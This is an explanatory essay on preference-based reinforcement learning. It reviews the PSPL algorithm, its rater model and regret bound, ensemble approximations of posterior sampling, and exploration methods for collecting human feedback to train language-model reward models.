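Developers often start with old comparisons and care only about the final policy. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*. Their algorithm, PSPL (Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning), first builds posteriors from N old comparisons. It then collects K new ones and outputs the best policy for the most probable reward and transitions. They measure its success by simple regret, the expected loss of that final policy.

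PSPL is inspired by top-two Thompson sampling, which Russo proposed in 2016 for finding the best action in a bandit problem. Ordinary Thompson sampling eventually plays the action it estimates to be best nearly all the time, so it learns little about the others. The top-two version redraws until it has a second candidate that differs from the first, and often plays the second. *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes such methods as apparently statistically optimal and computationally efficient in bandits. But PSPL makes only two independent draws and doesn't redraw if they lead to the same policy, so its online loop is essentially that of DPS.

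What is new is the model of the rater, whose competence has two parts. Deliberateness b (β in the paper) measures how consistently raters follow their own judgement. Knowledge ρ (λ in the paper) measures how close that judgement is to the truth. The rater works from a distorted reward parameter ϑ, which is normal with mean θ* and standard deviation 1/ρ in each coordinate, and

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₀) = sigmoid(b·(φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₀))·ϑ).

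With b = 0, the rater picks either trajectory with equal probability. With a very large b, the rater always picks the trajectory that looks better under ϑ, even if ϑ is wrong.

The two flaws affect learning differently. In the toy problem, the true rewards are 0.5 for left and 1 for right, so going right twice is better than going left twice by 1. A rater with b = 2 and perfect knowledge prefers going right twice 88% of the time, and the agent can average out the mistakes. With ρ = 2, there is a 24% chance that the rater's ϑ ranks left above right. If it does, more answers from that rater make the agent more confident in the wrong ranking.

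Agnihotri and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the simple regret is at most of order

√(δ₂·S²AH³/K),

up to logarithms, where δ₂ shrinks exponentially as N grows. The toy case shows that this can't be right for every rater. With enough old comparisons the bound is close to zero, yet 24% of raters with ρ = 2 would lead the agent to a policy that loses 1. The formula for the rater's error rate, on which δ₂ depends, also gives a lower rate for a less knowledgeable rater. A similar calculation for bandits in the paper's appendix has the opposite sign, which makes more sense. The theorem is therefore weak evidence for PSPL, and the case for the algorithm rests on experiments.

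In the experiments, the agent samples from an approximate posterior. For each draw, it keeps each new comparison with probability 0.75 and each old one with probability 0.6, and shifts the centre of the prior by a random amount. It then finds the most probable reward and transitions given the altered data and prior. The shift matters where data are scarce. For example, if the agent has only one comparison involving right and that comparison is new, it is missing from a quarter of the draws, and in those draws only the shifted prior determines the reward of right.

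These draws vary less than draws from the posterior would. When there are many comparisons, keeping each with probability p gives a spread of about √((1 − p)/p) times that of the posterior. This factor is 0.58 for new comparisons and 0.82 for old ones. The worst-case theory for linear rewards, by contrast, requires noise much wider than the posterior.

In RiverSwim and Mountain Car, PSPL had lower regret than both DPS and the optimistic method of Pacchiano and colleagues. DPS had access to the 1,000 old comparisons, but the optimistic method did not because it has no way to use them. The rater in this test had ρ = 50, so its reward estimates were off by only about 0.02. In further runs, more old comparisons and a more competent rater both lowered regret. PSPL still beat the baselines when Agnihotri and colleagues gave it the wrong b or ρ. This matters in practice because ρ is nearly impossible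 to estimate when each environment provides only one ϑ.

The largest test used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset with more than 500,000 human comparisons of images generated from text prompts. The image generator starts from noise and removes it in 50 steps. Agnihotri and colleagues treat these steps as an episode, with the partly cleaned image as the state and the predicted noise as the action. They used 50,000 existing comparisons, compressed the images to 128 × 128 pixels, and ran 100,000 new episodes for each cluster of prompts. The final images scored higher than those from DPS, and training took 3.7 hours, compared with 3.5 for DPS.

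However, the new answers and the grades for the results came from the same formula, which combined two automatic quality scores. People also couldn't provide 100,000 comparisons per cluster. The reward model was still linear, with features for how well the image matches the prompt, the size of the predicted noise and the step number. The step numbers add up to the same total in every trajectory, so that feature cancels in every comparison.

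### How an ensemble stands in for a posterior

Perturbing the data can give exact posterior samples when rewards are linear. Suppose the agent sees total scores with normal noise of variance 1, and the prior is normal with mean zero and variance 1/λ. The agent draws θ₀ from the prior and a standard normal number zᵢ for each score, and minimises

sum over i of (yᵢ + zᵢ − φᵢ·θ)² + λ‖θ − θ₀‖².

The solution is

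θ̃ = θ̂ + Σ⁻¹·(λθ₀ + sum over i of zᵢφᵢ).

The bracketed term has covariance λI + (sum over i of φᵢφᵢᵀ) = Σ, so the added noise has covariance Σ⁻¹ΣΣ⁻¹ = Σ⁻¹, which is exactly the posterior covariance. The agent does not have to compute a matrix square root to get this noise.

The same method works for a neural network, where Σ doesn't exist. The agent perturbs the data, draws a random starting function, and trains the network. Training a large network from scratch for every draw would take far too much computation, so the usual shortcut is an ensemble, a fixed set of M networks that the agent keeps updating. To make a draw, the agent picks one of them at random.

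An agent that samples from an ensemble can miss policies it would still explore by sampling from the full posterior. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of being the best. In an ensemble of 10 independent posterior draws, there is a 90% chance that the policy is not the best under any member, and with 100 members the chance is still 37%. In that case, the agent won't try the policy until new data make it the best under some member, whereas with a fresh posterior draw each round, it would try the policy about once every hundred rounds.

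Many ensembles also leave out the noise zᵢ and rely only on different starting functions. In the linear case, this makes them overconfident. After n observations of a single reward, the posterior has a standard deviation of 1/√(λ + n), while the spread of such an ensemble is only √λ/(λ + n). With λ = 1 and n = 99, these are 0.1 and 0.01.

Another substitute adds noise only to the network's last layer, which computes the reward as w·φ, where φ is the output of the layers below. If those layers stay fixed, φ is an ordinary feature vector, and the agent can use Σ and normal noise as before. This requires only one network, but the agent treats the features as correct. If the lower layers give nearly the same φ to two responses that people rate very differently, Σ shows almost no uncertainty about the difference in their rewards. Whenever the lower layers change, the agent must recompute Σ from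 all past answers.

None of the regret bounds carries over to these substitutes. The worst-case proofs require noise at least as wide as a proven error bound, and no such bound exists for a trained network. The Bayesian proofs require exact posterior draws, and even a small error in the draws can do lasting harm, for example when no ensemble member favours the best policy.

### Language models

For a language model, each prompt is usually a single decision among candidate responses, so there are no transitions to learn, and planning for a sampled reward just means picking the candidate with the highest score. Sampling the reward is harder. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) describes sampling from the posterior as intractable for nearly all reward models at language-model scale, and a reward posterior as hard to turn into a model that writes text. An early proposal, *Shattering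 the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023), avoids the second problem by keeping an ensemble of language models and letting a randomly chosen one write both responses in a comparison.

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, reported what they believed was the first evidence of a large benefit from exploration in this setting. Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, generated 100 candidates for each prompt. The reward model was an ensemble of 10 small networks that took Gemini Nano's last layer as input, while the language model stayed fixed. All 10 networks were trained on the same answers, and a penalty kept each close to its own random starting point.

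They compared four ways of choosing two responses:

- **Passive:** take two at random, as was standard practice.
- **Boltzmann:** favour responses with a high estimated reward, ignoring uncertainty.
- **Infomax:** take the pair for which the ensemble disagrees most about the probability of each answer.
- **Double Thompson sampling:** draw one network and take its favourite, then draw others until one has a different favourite. After 30 failed tries, pick the second response at random.

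Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed about 3,000 answers to reach the level that passive choice reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind, possibly because it keeps requesting feedback on responses that the data already show to be poor. Boltzmann exploration was the best of the methods that don't use uncertainty estimates. For one prompt with two responses, it settled on the wrong one. The ensemble initially made the same mistake, but its estimates remained uncertain and it eventually corrected the error.

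Gemini Pro, a larger model trained on real comparisons, simulated the human raters and also graded the results. It agreed with about 75% of held-out human choices. For its final responses, the agent used its reward model to pick the best of 100 candidates, so the experiment didn't test whether the gain persists when the language model itself is trained.

Two years later, many of the same researchers addressed this in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). They update both the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model after every 64 answers. Each of the 100 ensemble members adds two small networks to the main reward estimate, one that keeps its random initial weights and one that learns. Where there are data, the learning network can cancel out the random one, and elsewhere the members continue to disagree. The random network plays the role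 of θ₀ in the linear recipe, but again nothing corresponds to the noise zᵢ.

For each prompt, the language model writes 16 responses, and the agent asks about the pair on which the ensemble members' predicted probabilities vary most. This method, infomax, performed worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024. Asghari and colleagues compare four algorithms, but Thompson sampling is not one of them. Infomax may waste fewer questions here because the language model improves during training and so produces fewer poor responses.

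With fewer than 20,000 answers, the new method matched a standard approach that used 200,000. The standard approach collects all its answers on responses from the original language model before training anything. The tenfold gain therefore comes from several changes, including continuous updating and a small positive constant in the training signal that prevents performance from collapsing partway through. A version with these changes but no uncertainty estimates did much better than the standard approach, though not as well as the full method.

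Asghari and colleagues project a 1,000-fold gain at a million answers. To get this figure, they extend a curve fitted to the standard approach's results from 200,000 answers, where the data end, to a billion. The raters were again simulated, this time by a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The original argument for sampling is also weaker for language models, because an agent can easily compute an optimistic score for each of 16 or 100 candidate responses. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for example, uses the ensemble's mean plus or minus a multiple of its standard deviation as upper and lower limits for each response's reward. Sampling would regain its computational advantage in long conversations, where an early response affects what the user says later. Dwaracherla et al. and Asghari et al. both left that problem to future work.

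Some researchers doubt that choosing questions carefully helps much with today's models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title by comparing active and random selection at equal budgets. It tests direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The active method first selects prompts on which the language model is uncertain, then filters response pairs by their difference in reward. Strong pretrained models already produce varied and relevant responses, so a random pair may be informative enough. But the active method uses the language model's uncertainty about what to write, which differs from uncertainty about what people prefer, so the comparison doesn't directly test methods that measure disagreement within an ensemble of reward models.
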